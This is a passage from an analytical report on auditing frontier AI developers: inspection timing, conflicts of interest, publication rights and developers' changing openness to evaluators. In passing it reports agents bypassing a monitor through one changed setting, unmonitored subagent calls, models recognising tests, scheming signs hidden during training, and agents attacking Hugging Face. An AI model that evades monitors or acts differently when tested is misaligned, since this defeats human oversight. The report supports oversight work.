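A random policy only works if the auditor carries it out. If everyone expects the company to behave well, a busy auditor will be tempted to skip a visit. Skipped visits are harder to detect under a random policy than under a fixed schedule, because a long gap between random visits could be chance. Varas and colleagues suggest that a regulator with many firms could commit to inspecting a certain share of them in each period. This would work less well for frontier AI because there are only a handful of firms.

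*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) reaches a different result from Varas and colleagues, partly for this reason. In its model, the inspector gets the most compliance from regular inspection cycles, which pause while the firm is reporting its own breach. For AI developers, one remedy would be to draw the audit dates in advance and give a sealed list to a third party, who could later confirm that the auditor had kept to it.

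### What happened when inspectors came to factories and hospitals

The clearest evidence against a predictable schedule comes from air pollution monitoring. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors run only every sixth day, on a fixed schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air in these places was significantly worse on the other five days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods, when a city was at greater risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. The American Economic Association notes that counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining.

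Predictable inspections can be easier to evade when they are frequent. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes a field experiment on illegal sales of hake. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and mystery shoppers recorded what the vendors did. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other arrangement, presumably because these visits gave them the best chance to learn the schedule. Freezing the fish, another way around enforcement, also became more common in markets with predictable visits, rising from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second.

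People can still behave differently during an inspection that comes as a surprise. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, arrives unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stays for a week. Using data from 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, against 7.21% in the other weeks. In major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be very small. The number of admissions and the length of stay did not change significantly.

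The hospitals could not have prepared for a date they didn't know, so the improvement was probably a response to being watched. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the researchers had not yet established which changes in behavior mattered. The results also show a limit of random timing. Hospitals are visited once every 18 to 36 months, so the chance of an inspection in any given week is only about one in a hundred. That chance evidently didn't keep staff as vigilant as the inspectors' presence did.

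Workplace inspections seem to have had a longer effect. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 Californian workplaces that the safety regulator had picked at random with 409 eligible ones it hadn't picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs than the others, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The study followed injuries for four years after the inspection. The effect probably lasted longer than in the hospitals because a guard fitted to a machine stays there after the inspector leaves, while extra attention fades.

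This study compared firms chosen at random for inspection with firms that were not inspected. Its results show that inspections help, but not that unannounced inspections help more than scheduled ones, although the study is sometimes read as support for surprise visits.

Choosing firms at random can be a poor use of inspectors. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally concentrated on suspected offenders. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same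 number of random ones would have. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) calculated that the random visits cost plants about half as much as ordinary ones, because they were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

The extra visits went to plants that were unlikely to have a serious unknown problem (a low p in the formula for an audit's value). Auditors of AI developers should therefore choose what to audit by risk, for example an unreleased model with wide permissions, and randomize only the day. But some random checks remain useful for finding problems that nobody suspects, since the regulator in India targeted its inspections well and still had poor information about pollution.

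### How far surprise helps with an AI developer

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a predictable audit schedule gives an AI developer time to curate documents and influence staff. But they think surprise adds little when an auditor examines something that is hard to manipulate in advance. A company can restart a monitor, clear a backlog of alerts or tighten an agent's permissions in an afternoon. It would have much more trouble rewriting months of training logs consistently, and an auditor who caught it would have found falsified records, which are more serious than neglect. This suggests that auditors should check current settings and alert queues unannounced, but make appointments to review training records and hold long interviews.

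Surprise also doesn't help auditors find flaws that the company doesn't know about. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting made an agent's traffic look as if it didn't come from Claude Code, so it bypassed the monitor. A separate bug left calls by subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored. Anthropic could not have hidden these flaws before a scheduled visit, since it hadn't discovered them. To find them, the auditor needed time and technical knowledge of the systems much more than surprise.

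Unannounced visits are harder to arrange at an AI company than at a restaurant. The company has to vet the auditors, give them secured devices and supervise them, and it might have to pause a large training run. The company could do much of this in advance. If it vetted a group of auditors and set up their accounts once a year, those auditors could later ask without notice to see that morning's alerts, for example.

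Audits are also harder because a model may recognize that it is being tested. This problem, called evaluation awareness, worried METR in its review of Opus 4.6. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. An unannounced audit doesn't solve this problem if the auditor gives the model something that looks like a test. Standard tests can miss bad behavior for other reasons too. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

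Auditors can get around part of this problem by reading records of the model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to think it is being tested. They can also examine checkpoints throughout training. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research has found that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues an aim of its own, can increase during training and then disappear from view. An auditor who came only at the end, announced or not, could miss them.

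Conditions at AI companies also change quickly. If quality in the model by Varas and colleagues comes up for renewal twelve times a year instead of once, with the other values unchanged, the longest workable gap between fixed inspections falls from six and a half months to about three weeks, and random inspections must come about once a month. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast safety practices change inside AI developers. But companies do give their agents new tools, permissions and models within weeks, and if an auditor has to visit every three weeks, the audit might as well be continuous.

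### Audits triggered by events

If auditors can't stay at a company continuously, they can agree with it on events that will bring them back. Charnock and colleagues suggest a major increase in capability, new access to tools, a change in monitoring or permissions, a serious incident, or evidence that a safety control has failed. This sends scarce auditors where risk has just changed. If the company instead chose when to be audited, it might be most willing to invite auditors when it expected good results.

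However, most of these events are visible only inside the company, so the auditor depends on the company to report them. The two may also disagree about whether a change was large enough to count. Event triggers therefore work better alongside regular audits, like the quarterly reports discussed earlier, than on their own. A regular audit can check whether the company reported the events it should have.

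### What continuous monitoring needs and what it costs

Charnock and colleagues conclude that continuous assessment of AI developers is probably already justified, and they point to resident inspectors in other industries. American slaughterhouses may not process animals for human food without a federal inspector present, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and federal examiners work permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These examples show that resident inspection is feasible, but not that it works better than frequent visits. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, the longest completed embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems was METR's at Anthropic, which lasted three weeks.

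Resident auditors have practical advantages. The company sets up their access once, they don't have to relearn its systems at each visit, and they can start investigating an incident the same day. They can also check that repairs last. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within 24 hours of METR finding it, but an auditor would have to stay or return to check whether the fix still worked after the next software change.

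The auditors would need access to live monitoring systems, agent logs, sandboxes and internal models, and to the staff who run them. They would also need a way to review far more records than people can read. In one method that Charnock and colleagues describe, AI models grade large numbers of transcripts, auditors calculate overall rates of bad behavior from the grades, and people read a small sample. The AI graders also make mistakes. Even to investigate a single incident, the Hugging Face attack, the outside team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

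A continuous record also depends on the company's willingness to keep it running. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 air monitors for signs that the American local governments running them shut them down when they expected bad air. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI developer that runs its own logging could do something similar, or could lose data by accident, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier shows. Auditors should therefore receive an alert when a log stops, and compare the logs with an independent source, such as records of computing use. METR found in its pilot with four companies that developers also differ in how thoroughly they keep records of computing use.

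The arrangement burdens both developers and auditors. Developers must supply engineers and security staff, and they expose more of their trade secrets, including some unrelated to the audit. Testing a live monitor can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, although the developer can reduce this by tagging the auditors' traffic. The auditors' main difficulty is staffing. Two residents at each of five developers would be only ten people, but Charnock and colleagues want them to cover monitoring, security controls and model alignment, and some of that work requires the skills of a senior alignment researcher.

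Auditors who spend years in the same office may also become too friendly with the people they assess. Rotating them reduces this risk but loses some of the familiarity with the company that makes resident auditors useful. Having colleagues who don't work at the company regularly review the findings would preserve more of it. It is also unclear whether a permanent presence would keep staff alert. The hospital study covered only one week of observation, and employees who see the same auditors every day may stop noticing them.

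As long as auditors are too scarce for permanent teams everywhere, Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic reviews without a fixed end date, followed by further investigation when something important changes. Spot checks could fill some of the time between reviews. Varas and colleagues' "holiday" would let auditors skip these checks just after a thorough review, but it should be short at a company that changes its agents' permissions every few weeks.

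## Which terms does an audit need at any time?

Even a well-timed audit can be useless. The auditor may hold back criticism to win the company's next contract, or may have too few skilled people to find problems. The company may stop the auditor from publishing, or may ignore the findings. The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from western India, where economists and a regulator changed who chose and paid factories' auditors.

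### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and sent its report to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

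These safeguards didn't work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors and factories said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Factories could shop around for an auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in work.

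In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator tried a different system on about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. The other factories kept the old system. The new one had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
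- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of the factories, when only 19% belonged there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

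Under the new system, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common, at roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories with the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group increase the estimate, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the new system made auditors report honestly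 than that it reduced pollution.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all four and there were too few factories to test each separately. The changes also depend on one another. Repeat checks are a weak deterrent if factories still choose their auditors, since lenient auditors still win business. An assigned auditor that nobody checks can keep the higher fee and take a side payment. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

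Two observations suggest that the accuracy bonus and the rechecks each mattered. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one. However, the bonus started everywhere at once, so another change at that time could have caused the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system soon after a college rechecked another of their clients in that system, presumably because they realised that it could happen again.

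A rough calculation with invented figures shows why repeat audits and penalties work better when the client can't choose its auditor. Suppose a critical report makes an auditor 30 percentage points more likely to lose a client worth $1 million. Honesty then costs the auditor $300,000 on average. If another body repeats 20% of audits and detects every softened report among them, the penalty has to exceed $1.5 million before honesty pays. If the client can't choose its auditor, a critical report loses the auditor no business, so even a small penalty is enough.

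The comparison with AI has limits. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same instrument, but no instrument can check whether a developer's argument about sabotage is sound. A second team could still rerun some of the tests on the same version of a model, or regrade a sample of transcripts. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, many more than could now examine a frontier developer. But even a random choice among three qualified teams would stop a developer from picking the friendliest.

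The accuracy bonus also raises the question of what auditors should be paid for. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) argues that paying them for every fault they find would backfire. In its mathematical model, auditors decide whether to invest in good detection methods, and AI companies see that decision before choosing whether to cut corners. Good auditors deter companies from cutting corners, which leaves no faults to find and no reward for the investment, so auditors stop investing. Bova recommends that governments pay auditors unless there is evidence that they missed unsafe behavior they should have found.

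Gujarat's bonus had a similar advantage, because auditors could earn it as easily at a clean factory as at a dirty one. The model's main results assume 50 AI companies, though, and such incentives help less when about ten firms dominate the market, which is closer to the situation in frontier AI. The government must also be able to discover what the auditors missed.

### The evaluators' open letter and the Accenture arrangement

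In September 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its first condition is independence. Frontier AI companies should not own, govern or do other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them. Evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.

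The other four conditions are:

- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and the company may redact only to protect a short list of interests, within a time limit.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
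- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture doesn't seem to meet the first condition. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will do the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and already has a joint business group with Accenture, part of a partnership that began in December 2025. NPR notes that this partnership promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in business, and that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address the potential conflict of interest.

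The fee doesn't break the condition as long as it doesn't depend on the findings. The joint business is the bigger problem, because a harsh report from Faculty could damage a partnership that may be worth more to Accenture than the evaluation. Faculty won't necessarily soften its findings, but outsiders would have difficulty telling if it did. Some of the letter's signatories run organisations that could do the same work as Accenture, so a strict rule about other business also suits them.

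Anthropic said it would pay auditors directly for now because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources (CNBC, 2026). It was also discussing pilots in which METR and other non-profits would use their own funds.

### Conflicts that remain when the auditor refuses payment

METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, and CNBC reports that it took no money from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. This removes the most obvious motive for leniency, but METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and free use of their products. It has disclosed that this dependence gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. According to NPR's summary of METR's disclosures in one report, some of its staff and collaborators have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and it rents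 space in a research centre that also houses some of those employees.

Non-profit auditors can also have less direct ties to AI companies, through their donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He borrows a test from METR's own conflict policy: if the evaluator published every detail of a possible conflict, would a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less? He thinks people would be suspicious of a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry.

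*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the conditions of an evaluation. Its checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff *currently* work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the team could still answer "No". By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

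AEF-1 is also less strict about an assessor's ties to a developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Bak-Coleman writes, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could do the work. A rival's stake might make an assessor too harsh. Goodfire may also have a reason to be too lenient with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

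None of these ties is evidence that an evaluator changed a conclusion. Based on its work at Anthropic that November, METR said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, which was not a favourable finding for the company. The field also could not easily avoid all such ties. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. But asking evaluators about the past four years and any current job talks would be easy, and an evaluator who is negotiating for a job could leave the team.

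### Too few people for the work

Even an honest auditor will miss things if its team is too small. Auditors are growing quickly, but they started very small. CNBC reports that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. In August, METR announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in a year and raised $40 million. The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

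An auditor doesn't need as many staff as the developer it audits, just as an accounting firm doesn't need as many as its client. But the staffing gap is large even for a modest programme. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, which is only one of several subjects that need attention. If five developers each hosted four such teams all year, the teams would need 120 people, more than twice METR's staff.

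Measures to protect trade secrets could make the shortage worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another. Short notice has a similar effect. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A small organisation must then either keep skilled people idle or take them off other work.

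The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why investigators' skill matters as well as their number. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises. They pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, Reuters reports. Investigators who knew less about such records might have assumed the first set was complete and written a confident report based on it.

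### Can paid commercial auditors supply the scale?

Large consulting firms can hire and train people, move them between clients, and keep working when donors lose interest. If every frontier developer is to have on-site auditors, paid commercial firms may be the only ones that can supply enough of them soon. On this view, an imperfect audit by Faculty is better than a long wait for a perfectly independent auditor with staff available. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditing needs a viable business model, but also that true third-party evaluation needs financial independence.

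This is a serious argument for paying commercial auditors, but a much weaker one for letting developers choose them. Gujarat's auditors were private firms before, during and after the experiment. The new system paid them almost twice as much, but the factory no longer chose or paid the auditor, and somebody else checked the work.

AI developers could fund audits in a similar way. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or an average of at least $200 million a year. If five developers each put 5% of $200 million into a common fund every year, it would receive $50 million a year. An independent board could use the fund to hire non-profits and consulting firms and assign them to developers. Until such a fund exists, Anthropic could let a non-profit that it doesn't pay recheck a random sample of Faculty's work, as the engineering colleges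 did with the factory audits.

Governments could also do more of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear energy and finance. It finds that public bodies tend to be more involved where the risks are severe or uncertain, the information is sensitive, claims are expensive to verify, and a few firms dominate the market. Auditors chosen by the company are more flexible, but may be lenient to win more work.

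Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to the model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could review company governance and security and run tests that only need a model's inputs and outputs. In a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU, public bodies might need hundreds of employees for their share of the work, though Stein and colleagues call this estimate rough. Their study describes who audits whom in other industries and doesn't measure which arrangement works best. Still, this division would reserve the most independent auditors for the questions where a lenient answer would do the most damage.

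### Publishing without the company's permission

If companies can block audit reports, the published ones give a false picture even if each is honest. Suppose auditors examine 100 companies and find serious problems at 30, and 20 of those 30 block their reports. The public then sees serious problems in 10 of 80 reports and concludes that one company in eight has them, when the true figure is nearly one in three.

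Companies can remove the parts of a report that matter, so few would need to block the whole report. Reuters reports that one contract it saw for evaluating AI models forbids the evaluator to publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's training could help a rival. But readers may need the same details to judge the risk. Auditors can reduce this problem by marking where they removed something and explaining whether it affects their conclusions.

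A formal right to publish may not be enough if the auditor has to be invited back. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research, the non-profit where Greenblatt works, said that OpenAI's redactions and their own edits in response to its feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that their drafting, editing and redactions were influenced by a worry that developers might be less willing to call in outsiders after a serious incident. This restraint may have been sensible, and the investigators deserve credit for admitting it, but it is also a drawback of access by invitation that nobody could detect by reading a contract.

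An earlier audit of AI products avoided the problem because the auditors didn't need permission. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They named the companies, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii, and showed that all three systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos.

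| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had improved by 18 to 30 percentage points, while the two new ones, Amazon and Kairos, made about as many mistakes as the others had before the publicity. This suggests that naming companies made them act, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit, so they may have been improving too. The auditors also didn't choose the companies at random. Because the companies knew what the test measured, they could improve their scores on it without becoming equally accurate elsewhere.

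Amazon disputed the audit results, then suspended police use of its face recognition software in June 2020. IBM left the general face recognition business the same month. Both decisions came during nationwide protests against police violence, so it's hard to say how much the audits contributed.

Publicity may be less effective on frontier developers than it was on the face recognition companies. Those companies could fix an embarrassing fault by retraining a product, which also made it better for customers. A frontier developer gives up much more if it must delay its best model or slow down its own research. Outsiders also can't test an unreleased model without an invitation, so the auditors who know most about the dangers are the least free to publicise them.

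### Making findings costly to ignore

The main threat to factories in Gujarat was punishment by the regulator, not publication. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cited about a quarter of them for violations and cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten. Yet it gave most audit reports only a formal review, because it believed they were inaccurate. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them. Because the regulator had little reason to read false reports, factories had little reason to fear them, so false reporting and weak follow-up sustained each other.

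The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Once the reports became more accurate, the dirtiest factories made large cuts in pollution, while those slightly over the limit changed little. This is probably why compliance barely rose even though average pollution fell. Reserving harsh penalties for extreme violations may therefore do little to prevent smaller ones.

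Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. One partial remedy, from the open letter, is to give evaluators prompt and unfiltered contact with the company's board. Directors can overrule a manager who wants to ignore a finding, and once warned in writing, they can't claim they didn't know. But they may still do nothing if they share the manager's priorities.

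A developer could commit itself further by agreeing before the audit how it will respond to each type of finding. For instance, if auditors discover that agents can avoid the monitoring system, the developer would withdraw those agents' access to sensitive systems until the auditors had retested the repair. For less urgent findings, it might have 30 days to fix the problem or explain in writing why it won't. The auditors would then publish a list of unresolved findings. The developer could still refuse to act, but it would have to break a specific promise in public, which is harder than quietly disagreeing with advice.

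Smaller findings should have consequences too. If only a finding of imminent catastrophe can delay a model, a developer has little reason to repair a monitor that misses a few percent of its agents' actions, and an auditor who reports such a gap will struggle to get anyone's attention. A modest, automatic penalty, such as tighter limits on the agents until the monitor works, would give managers a reason to fix the gap while it is still small.

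## How has developers' openness to auditors changed since 2023?

In 2023, outsiders tested frontier models before release but saw little else of the companies that made them. Over the next three years, developers also showed outsiders unreleased models, internal documents and monitoring systems, but were slower to give up control over publication. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made almost the same promise to auditors on the same day, but within ten weeks their companies had offered quite different terms.

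### Tests before release, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. One of the testers was the group that later became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center. The group could not examine the final version of the model, or fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts might miss. It said it would need to do both to judge reliably whether the released model was dangerous. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and later described its early tests for OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, without formal commitments on access.

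In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give government testers at the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) early access to its next frontier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, had earlier accused it of breaking a promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety. Altman reaffirmed that promise when he announced the early access. In May, OpenAI had also dropped contract terms that required employees to keep silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted. The offer to the institute was therefore one of several steps OpenAI took to try to restore confidence in its safety work.

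By 2025, outsiders could test models much closer to the finished product. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers. They had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch, which closed one of the two gaps in the GPT-4 test. For GPT-5, released later that year, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking, and let outside teams use their own methods.

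Companies still influenced what the public learned. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reported outside findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", which left the company to judge what was relevant. METR has disclosed that under earlier arrangements it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it could examine the company's reasoning about the model and some of the internal material behind that reasoning, rather than only test the model. In the March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also compared the redacted report with the original and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Readers still couldn't see the redacted passages, but they had an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic was right to remove them. The same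 month, METR completed its three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, an exercise that a member of Anthropic's staff had initiated.

### Four developers in one assessment

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had to get Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to accept a single process. Each company gave METR access to its best internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about their capabilities and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report last and published it on May 19, 2026, two months after the assessment window closed.

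The companies had no right to approve the public report and could no longer reject METR's conclusions, though they could still keep facts secret. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on the earlier arrangements, and said the exercise gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than previous outside evaluations.

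However, METR made large concessions to get four competitors to take part. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved some of its non-public information for release. Readers of the report therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that several interesting details supporting its main claims were left out without a note.

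METR also set a high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Without comparisons, a company with unusually weak monitoring has less to fear from the report, and customers or legislators can't tell which company to press for improvements. One reader commented that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that later assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. It tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

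### The September pledges

By September 2026, AI companies were under much more pressure to admit auditors. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and METR and Redwood Research had published their investigation in August. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. Partly because of the attack, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about where the technology was heading, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

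On September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", as Reuters reports. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day, also promising "employee-like access". In its open letter of September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum also cites supportive posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

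Within days, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings, but that a company and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. Such an agreement could give assessors less than employee-like access. An employee who notices something odd in a log can usually ask a colleague about it and follow the answer into another system, while an assessor with an agreed scope may have to negotiate first. A month before any contract was public, OpenAI's position already allowed for narrower access than Altman had promised.

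On September 22, OpenAI said that outside groups would be able to assess its models during training, not only before launch. But it named no partner and set no terms of access, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. A week later, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised in it to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

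Developers were less open in private negotiations than in their public statements. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators might pass secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work. That might protect trade secrets, but it would discourage staff from speaking frankly to the evaluators. By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible in its talks with some evaluators.

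Both companies at least partly disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

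### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

During these talks, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak and Balesni both link their dismissal from OpenAI to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason only verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that in his exit call, OpenAI told him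 he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and had been unable to get IT to remove her access.

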